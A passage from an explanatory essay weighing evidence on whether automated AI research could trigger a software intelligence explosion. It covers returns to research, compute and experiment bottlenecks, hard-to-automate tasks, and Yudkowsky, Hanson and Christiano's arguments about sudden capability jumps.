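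Tadepalli therefore splits software progress in two. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Each has its own version of r, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that people must do. Improving capability alone means that a fixed number of chips must cover more tasks, and the workforce never grows.

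Tadepalli estimates r for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by that of research staff at frontier companies, about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithmic units, that is 0.92 divided by 0.86, so r is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Estimating r for capability takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of the growth to software. He then looks at how human working time is spread over short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting r is 3.45, with an interval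 from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both figures are above 1, but the efficiency figure is only just above it. Both were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading that percentage as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a firmer finding.

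The speed of efficiency progress also accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where progress was slowest, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it was fastest. Tadepalli averages four published estimates of this speed, which differ widely. Prices for running models suggest that efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year, excluding gains from cheaper chips. A study that retrained old model designs found that almost all the gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on training at ever larger scale. Without the gains that depended on scale, efficiency improved only about 9 per cent a year. Using the 3.2-fold figure alone would make r about 1.4, while using the 9 per cent figure alone would make it 0.1. The lower figure is hard to dismiss because a software intelligence explosion could not count on a growing stock of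 chips.

Tadepalli's distinction makes an explosion look less certain than a single number would, but the model may also miss much of the value of a better researcher, which could speed an explosion up. The model defines capability as doing tasks that people can do, so an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task.

### How long each generation takes

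There is also a problem with the mathematics. Whenever r is above 1, the standard law sends software to infinity at a definite date, such as 46 months in the example. No one expects that to happen, and Ord shows that it comes partly from the form of the equation. Suppose each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number grows, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The growth rate then rises forever, but software never becomes infinite in a finite time. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. It has the same threshold of 1 but is otherwise a different number.)

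The law also treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and keep halving, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total time has no limit. Software can therefore reach infinity in a finite time in the first case but not in the second, however large the gain in each round.

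Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get anywhere near zero. If the shortest possible generation is three months, and each one makes the software 30 per cent better, then once generations get that short, software improves nearly threefold a year and the growth rate stops rising. He finds it plausible that progress would start at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter, continue steadily at machine speed, and finally level off as the AI approaches some limit.

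That path is more believable than a curve that rises to infinity, but it isn't necessarily safer, because the steady machine speed could still be many times the human speed. Much would depend on how short the rounds can get, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord's analysis also implies that an estimate of r today cannot establish whether growth will run away. That depends on returns over the whole path of AI progress, and researchers can measure only the part already covered. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but later returns could change the outcome in either case.

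### Does falling research productivity rule it out?

Thorstad thinks the case against is much stronger than that. He says it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, meaning the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. One of his main arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. Besides the figures on chips, he points out that a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that handing the research to AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, and that even a slow decline in productivity would become very large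 after many rounds of self-improvement.

He is right that AI researchers would not escape this. But the growth law already includes it, since any β above zero means that research productivity falls as software improves. Progress still speeds up if the amount of effective research grows faster than productivity falls. Both the difficulty of research and the number of AI researchers compound. Take the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and suppose software improves a millionfold, or about 20 doublings. Each further percentage gain is then about 250 times as hard, but there are a million times as many AI researchers, who do about 4,000 times as much effective research after allowing for duplication. Progress is therefore about 16 times as fast as at the start.

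Thorstad uses the semiconductor industry to show how steeply returns diminish, but its returns were well above the threshold. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort, so r was about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar values for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. These values are somewhat too high for this purpose, because the spending they count paid for equipment as well as people, but not by enough to bring r near the threshold. Better chips did not automatically supply more chip researchers, so chip progress didn't run away. Drugs and crops have much worse records, and it is unclear which of these fields AI research will come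 to resemble.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it, citing chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. Ord replies that the usual chess rating system, Elo, is logarithmic, so a constant yearly gain in rating means that a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the scale. Estimates of r avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, but they can then only be used to predict a larger workforce. How much more intelligent its members could become remains open, and Thorstad's scepticism on that point is reasonable.

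Thorstad's best argument is that the acceleration may not last. In 1960, a well-known model projected from past trends that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth had been speeding up, but it later slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad raises the same objection to Chalmers, who supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, with an average person. That single observation comes from the earliest days of the field, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that returns will hold up through many generations of AI.

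Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad here, and Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall, reaching zero when no further improvement is possible. But they see no good reason to expect that limit just above the human level. People vary widely in ability, which suggests that humans are not close to a maximum. They also expect the first AI able to automate the research to take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so learning could probably become much more efficient.

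How much improvement must happen while returns to research stay high depends on what counts as an explosion. For AI as far above people as people are above mice, returns would have to stay high through a very large amount of improvement, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown they would. The tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate requires much less. Software would have to improve about 360-fold with r still at its present estimated value, which is a little over three years of progress at today's rate.

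## Could computing power, experiments and hard-to-automate tasks cap the speed?

The growth law has one input, research labour, but AI research also needs chips. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train a model with it. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays fixed, so if the AI workforce grew a thousandfold, each researcher would have at most a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The AI researchers also run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

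Good ideas might then spend most of their time waiting to be tested. How much this slows progress depends on whether the AI can make up for missing experiments by thinking more, for instance by designing each experiment better or predicting which ones aren't worth running.

### How far thought can replace experiments

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. The standard formula is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. It combines computing power C and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

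research effort = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight on computing power. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a).

Suppose the two weights are equal, computing power stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and research effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

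| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

At σ = 0.5, research behaves as if every project were half thinking and half waiting for chips to finish computing. Even if the thinking became instant, the waiting would remain, so research could go at most twice as fast. Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on the speedup, but the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

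*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for a software explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, and computing power doesn't affect the condition. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1 − a), which is 2 with equal weights and 3 if computing has two thirds of the weight. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if research gets easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

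These conditions are for growth that accelerates without limit, which isn't needed to compress years of progress into months. At σ = 0.9, effective research effort could rise at most 512-fold. Reaching that limit would still make progress about 42 times as fast if λ were 0.6 and research got no harder.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the spending of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research it wanted to do. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that decade. If computing and staff are easy to swap, companies should have bought a lot more computing per employee. In the model, when salaries double relative to the price of computing, the ratio of computing to staff rises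 by a factor of 2^σ, which is about 6 if σ is 2.58 and about 1.4 if σ is 0.5.

The data consisted of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and figures for training computation came from Epoch AI. Salaries came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and similar sources. The price of computing was the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

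They ran the calculation two ways. The first uses raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58, so labour and computing are good substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments the company could do at close to the size of a frontier training run, which is its research computing divided by its training computing. This gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

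The results differ because they depend on how large a useful experiment must be. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing for research and its frontier training run takes 100 units, so it can run ten full-size experiments. If the frontier run grows to 1,000 units, the same computing is enough for only one. If useful experiments can stay small, their price fell over the decade and companies bought many more of them per employee, as they would if experiments could replace staff. If experiments must grow with the frontier run, their price rose faster than salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on them, which suggests that they had no good substitute for experiments.

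Better algorithms alone don't avoid the second case. They make an experiment more informative, but they also improve the frontier model by the same proportion, so the experiment stays as far behind the frontier as before.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different samples and prices.

| Data | σ, raw computing power | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
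| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of 1, although the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. With equal weights, 0.89 would imply a ceiling of more than 300 times the original research effort, so even this estimate leaves room for a very large acceleration.

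The weakest part of the data is research computing. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for it, from a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computing for every three on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. They warn that it "could be badly wrong".

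Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate for the same company and year in which 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if it were wrong by the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the 2026 paper with seven others, and it calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

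### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Neither estimate of σ deserves much weight, so it is better to ask whether useful experiments have to get larger as frontier models grow. Some probably do. For example, a researcher who tested the transformer only in small training runs would have underrated it.

On the other side, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict how a large model will perform by fitting a curve to the results of a series of very small training runs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many of them.

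However, a fixed improvement in extrapolation raises the number of experiments only once and, as Whitfill and Wu note, leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. For acceleration to continue with σ near zero, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, learning as much from a ten-thousandth of the computing as they once did from a thousandth. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation. They also suggest making experiments more efficient, favouring approaches that need less computing, and looking for improvements that need no experiments.

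The curves are most reliable for predicting a model's average error in predicting text, but Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that a lower error does not guarantee a more useful model.

The randomised trials that Ho and Whitfill propose could settle much of this, but they would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

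The other way around a shortage of chips is to make more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for greater chip production. The last two loops are slower because they involve factories. A low σ could therefore prevent a software intelligence explosion but only delay one that includes chips. But if useful experiments have to be as large as frontier training runs, new chips allow more experiments only if the company doesn't use them all to make its training runs bigger.

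### Training runs that last months

Some steps take time no matter how many chips and researchers a company has. Chan and colleagues report that a frontier training run can take three months or more, but they know of no direct evidence on how much this would limit progress.

Such runs could set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If each run took three months, the company would get four generations a year, but each could be a much larger improvement than today's. Software efficiency currently improves about fortyfold every two years. If the AI researchers could prepare a gain of that size during each three-month run, progress would be eight times as fast as it is now. But they would find it hard to keep accelerating, because they would have to use the same model until the run ended.

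*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds in its model that, once the feedback is strong enough to amplify itself and research is already moving fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly the amplification can proceed. The paper also finds that when companies share improvements, the whole field can be self-amplifying even though no single company is.

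A company can shorten the wait by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, as developers already do, instead of starting again. It can also use more efficient training methods. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a three-month run to about nine days for a model of the same quality. But the more of that gain the company uses to shorten the run, the less it can use to improve the model.

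Improvements to the software that runs a finished model require no further training, and they enlarge the AI workforce as soon as engineers install them. But some of this software has limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already achieve 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, they can only improve twofold.

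Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much the workarounds can help. Long training runs seem likely to delay an intelligence explosion and limit its top speed. They would prevent one only if each generation brought small gains and the runs could not get much shorter.

### Data and slow feedback from the world

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Expert demonstrations may also run short, since people may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have.

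In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this by having models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. AI research suits this method in some ways, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether it improved. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) notes that AI can go from idea to test thousands of times in software without touching the physical world, whereas new drugs and chips need physical testing.

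Better methods may also reduce the need for data. According to a study of language models cited by Cunningham and colleagues, most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as giving the model more data. If that continues, a shortage of text need not stop progress.

Lambert is less optimistic about how much of this work AI can take over. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), he describes research on data as messy work that involves looking through examples and building intuitions. He cites Tülu 3, a project he worked on, where a small set of artificial data for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this "a lucky find" because no single score would have led an AI agent to it. A large enough AI workforce might make many such finds, but only if it tested the models broadly enough to notice them.

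A shortage of data might make an explosion uneven without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while a lack of data held back broad ones. AI might then become vastly better at AI research, mathematics and programming, while the need for laboratory results still limited progress in biology. That would be a software intelligence explosion in one sense, but it would not quickly produce AI far beyond human ability at everything.

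### The tasks left to people

AI might also be excellent at most research tasks and poor at a few essential ones. Benjamin Jones (2025) models this case in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (He is not Charles Jones, the economist who introduced the growth law.) His model treats research as a collection of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and a research team divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The results depend on the share of tasks that machines do, how good the machines are at them, and how much weak performance on one task limits progress on the rest. For the last, he mostly uses a value equivalent to σ = 0.5.

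Jones first considers what would happen if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. He gives these tasks a one-third share of research, because machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. Research would then go only 2.25 times as fast. Machine tasks caused a third of the delay, so removing them makes research 1.5 times as fast. They also no longer cost anything, so the whole budget can go to people instead of two thirds of it, which gives another factor of 1.5.

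Even this is generous, because the third includes microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which greater intelligence does not replace. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, the maximum falls to 1.44.

The limit rises quickly once AI starts taking over tasks that people do now. Jones's formula gives these maximum speeds for AI that is infinitely productive at everything it can do:

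| Share of current human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum pace compared with today |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 50 per cent | 9 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |
| 99 per cent | 22,500 times |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks people do now, however capable it is. Above that share, the required gain in machine productivity falls sharply, to about tenfold if AI takes over 80 per cent of the tasks. These figures cover only the immediate effect on the pace of research for a given budget, before research gets any harder.

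Jones has some evidence for such strong bottlenecks. He and a co-author estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the estimate for the typical field was close to his central value. But the estimates come from comparing people on research teams, so they may not apply to machines. He also points out that his computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This shows that one superhuman tool can do little for a field, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can move on to the next task once the first is no longer the bottleneck.

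Jones expects the effect to vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, he thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. In particle physics or drug development, where experiments are a large share of the work, it might speed up progress only modestly. AI research is somewhere in between, because almost all of it happens on computers but its experiments can be slow and expensive.

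The same arithmetic applies to the parts of an AI system. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress accelerates while AI improves the easy part, which could easily look like the beginning of an explosion, and then stalls on the hard part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

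Jones's table gives the limit for a fixed set of human tasks, but AI may keep taking over more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The table helps to explain why, because shrinking the human share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the limit a hundredfold, so research might never stay near it for long.

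The model also links research in different sectors. Better software can help people design chips, and better chips speed up software research. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the absolute rate of improvement by 0.7 per cent in software and 0.4 per cent in chips, and a 1 per cent improvement in chips raises it by 0.7 per cent in chips and 0.4 per cent in software. If only one of them improved, its percentage growth would slow over time, because its absolute rate of improvement would rise by less than its level. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the rate rises by 1.1 per cent in each, which is enough for growth to accelerate. In the full model, higher output also pays for more research, which adds another feedback loop.

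In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate software research completely and other sectors by only 5 per cent. Growth becomes infinite within six years. The infinity comes from the equations, as with the growth law, but the simulation shows that two weak feedback loops can produce explosive growth together even if neither could alone. Six years is also a long time compared with most accounts of a software explosion.

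Nobody has evidence on which tasks will resist automation or for how long. If some essential part of AI research always needed people, acceleration would eventually stop. But if people still had to do only 1 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling in Jones's model is so high that rising difficulty or a shortage of chips would probably stop acceleration first. If they still had to do 50 per cent, that would be a serious obstacle.

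### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert expects frictions like these to add up. He accepts that AI is already central to AI development and he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, but he thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He calls this lossy self-improvement. (He doesn't say what he would measure, but he means that there will be no fast takeoff.)

His first reason is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training run, he says more than 90 per cent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about software that would design AI models automatically,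 but it never changed his job.

This is a good argument against a large acceleration from AI that only writes code and tunes settings. A commenter on Lambert's 2025 essay largely agrees, and expects full automation of research engineering to speed up progress only about threefold. But the commenter points out that forecasts of an explosion depend on a later stage, when AI surpasses people at the whole job, including the messy work with data. Lambert's examples suggest that this stage may be a long way off, but they don't show what would happen once AI reached it.

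Lambert also doubts that anyone can direct so many agents. One researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. AI managers could do this instead, though Lambert expects them to soon run into the same problem, especially while the agents all think alike. Trammell expects that similarity to be temporary, because developers can alter artificial networks much more freely than human brains and should eventually be able to build AI teams more varied than human ones.

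Company politics could also slow progress, because someone has to decide which projects get the chips. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to give AI systems free use of billions of dollars' worth of computing. He considers this a minor friction, and a company could remove it by changing its mind. In the 2025 essay, he suggested a way for outsiders to check his view. If more computing for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would put research ahead of serving customers, so a falling share of computing for research would be a sign that he was right.

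His strongest doubt is whether AI would find a major new approach after automating engineering and routine experiments. He expects thousands of agents to be extremely good at improving known methods, but he does not expect that to produce a new approach on the scale of reasoning models, which learned to work through a problem before answering. He thinks a takeoff would need such an approach.

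## Could a few missing insights produce a sudden jump?

If somebody did find a new approach of the kind Lambert has in mind, the gain might be very large. On the large-insight view, a few discrete ideas account for most progress in AI, and one more could advance it a long way at once. Rising difficulty and scarce chips would then matter less, because researchers would be replacing their current methods instead of refining them.

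Yudkowsky set out this view in a series of posts during his 2008 debate with Hanson. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on until they have enough special cases to handle nearly everything they meet. Anyone who understands addition needs none of these special cases. Yudkowsky thinks programmers who gained a similarly general understanding of intelligence could suddenly pull ahead of those who lacked it.

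He distinguishes an insight from a cascade, in which one advance leads to a different one. Farming led to trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. A cascade can make history look abrupt even if effort is steady. A sudden rise in ability therefore does not show that a single insight caused it.

An insight could produce a jump by supplying the last missing component, by pushing self-improvement over a threshold, or by letting companies make much better use of chips they already own. Writers often combine these mechanisms, but each could work without the others.

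### A last missing component

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests that general intelligence may be a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom similarly thinks better algorithms could be very easy to achieve if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. The AI might then jump from below human level to far above it, because its other components had been improving for years with little visible benefit.

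Whether a few missing insights could produce a sudden jump depends on how a system's components combine. Suppose a system has ten components, nine of them equally good and the tenth only 1 per cent as good as the others. If the system's ability is the product of all ten, bringing the tenth up to the level of the others multiplies that ability by 100. If ability is the sum, the same improvement raises it by only about 11 per cent.

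For a missing insight to produce a sudden jump, someone also has to develop the other components while they are still of little use. Evolution can't do this, because a new gene normally has to be useful when it appears, and Yudkowsky accepts that a literal missing gear cannot explain human intelligence. Engineers can work on parts that aren't useful yet. The steam engine developed from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position.

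### A threshold for self-improvement

Yudkowsky illustrates a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. A tiny increase in k, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, is enough to turn a reaction that dies away into one that grows.

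For AI, k is roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. *Recursion Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose its programmers run it on its own code and it becomes 20 per cent faster. It can then find more improvements in the time available, so the gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8 per cent, and levels off at 25 per cent. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could also revise its own rules for finding better rules. It became champion of a war game without having played a human, but it too ran out of improvements.

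While k is below 1, an initial improvement eventually produces total gains of 1/(1 − k) times its own size. This multiple is 1.25 for the compiler, whose k is 0.2, and would be 10 at a k of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If k rises gradually, developers should therefore see improvements produce larger and larger total gains before k reaches 1. Fermi had this kind of warning when he withdrew a control rod in stages. The radiation rose and levelled off after each stage until the last, when it kept rising. But if one insight took k from 0.5 to 1.5, there would be no such warning. Yudkowsky expects a jump of this kind when AI becomes able to do AI theory, by which he means rewriting the standard AI textbook as well as its own code.

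Crossing the threshold would not necessarily cause fast growth. Fermi's pile took two minutes to double its output because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that if the reaction had not needed them, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. In AI, the corresponding delay is the time between generations, which Ord considers very important.

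Yudkowsky nevertheless expects a self-improving AI either to stall or to break through quickly. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argues that a gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter objected that the growth rate in his equation can have any value, so takeoff could happen at any speed between slow and fast. The commenter is right about the mathematics. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, self-improvement accelerated without limit, but its pace still took 23 months to double.

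Nobody knows how intelligent an AI must be to start an intelligence explosion. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues that Good set the threshold much too high by starting from a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. His reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. An AI less intelligent than a computer scientist might start an explosion by trying many more changes. But AI has advanced many times without exploding, so he gives the next advance much less than a 50 per cent chance of starting one.

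### Chips waiting for a better method

Forecasters call unused potential in existing computers a hardware overhang. Suppose a company owns a million chips and needs 10,000 of them to run one AI researcher, so it can run 100. If a new method needs only one chip per researcher, the company can run a million as soon as it installs the method. The jump is bigger if the company has bought more chips for the old method.

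Yudkowsky already thought in 2008 that hardware was far ahead of AI theory. He noted that human ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while an AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He allowed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI only ten times better at improving things. But each later improvement would also run on the larger machine and have a greater effect, which could push the AI over the threshold for self-improvement.

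The overhang is probably much bigger now that companies have built huge data centres for language models. But the companies already use those data centres to run their best methods, so the size of the jump depends on how much better a new method is than those.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Evolution seems to have produced such a jump at least once. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and diverged only a few million years ago, but only humans have writing, science and spacecraft. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, but humans took over the planet after the second. If the timeline of AI research were proportional to the past 500 million years of evolution, going from chimpanzee level to human level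 would take about a year.

In 2008, Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion that general intelligence has a threshold, because a few million years is long enough for many separate adaptations. He uses the evidence more carefully in his 2013 paper, pointing out that each further improvement in the brains of human ancestors does not seem to have taken evolution ten times as long as the last, as it would have if returns were diminishing steeply. He also notes that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better mental algorithms had made extra brain tissue less valuable, brains should therefore have shrunk as the algorithms improved. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms probably made extra tissue more valuable. This is decent evidence that better algorithms and more computing power can reinforce each other, but it doesn't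 show that any single change was decisive.

Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee comparison, which Yudkowsky quotes and disputes in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or passing on culture. So simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could have gone unused for a very long time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to make any simple, valuable change early, which would make progress smoother.

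Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small number of genetic changes turned something like a chimpanzee into a creature that could master an enormous range of new subjects. Small changes can therefore have very large effects, and AI researchers could come across such a change.

Christiano's answer is a good reason not to expect AI to jump just because human ability did, since it attributes the human jump to something that AI development mostly lacks. But developers could still miss a simple, valuable change for years after it became possible because they were looking in the wrong place.

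Some abilities may also have sharp thresholds even when someone is selecting for them. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average. At 95 per cent it lasts for about 20, and at 99 per cent for about 100. A small, steady gain in copying accuracy could therefore suddenly increase how much culture a species accumulates.

If culture explains most of the human advantage, however, the jump may not be repeatable, because a species can only once cross the threshold of using language and writing to build on each other's knowledge. Yudkowsky, who considers this objection at length, thinks it unlikely that humans have already crossed every large threshold, since they can't expand onto new hardware or rewrite their own code. This is a good reason to think minds could be much better than human ones, but a weaker reason to expect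 the improvement to come all at once, especially since language models start with much of humanity's written knowledge and may already have had most of the gain from culture.

### AlphaGo Zero

The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a much better documented case. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned from human games and used separate neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), a post by Yudkowsky, describes AlphaGo Zero as a simpler system. It consisted entirely of neural networks, used no hand-designed features and needed only four of Google's specialised AI chips to play. It was superhuman within three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet.

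Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, because a simple method had made centuries of human skill at Go unnecessary. In the MIRI post, he adds that a single laboratory, DeepMind, had pulled far ahead of everyone else. That should not happen if good AI needs many components from many companies, as Hanson's side implied. The system also improved extremely quickly even though it was not redesigning its own algorithm.

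Hanson replied that the debate is about systems that are good at a broad range of tasks, so one capable system that relies mainly on one simple tool is little evidence about how complicated a broad system has to be. He thinks it would be better to look at how complex broad systems are, and the human brain is arguably the only strong one so far.

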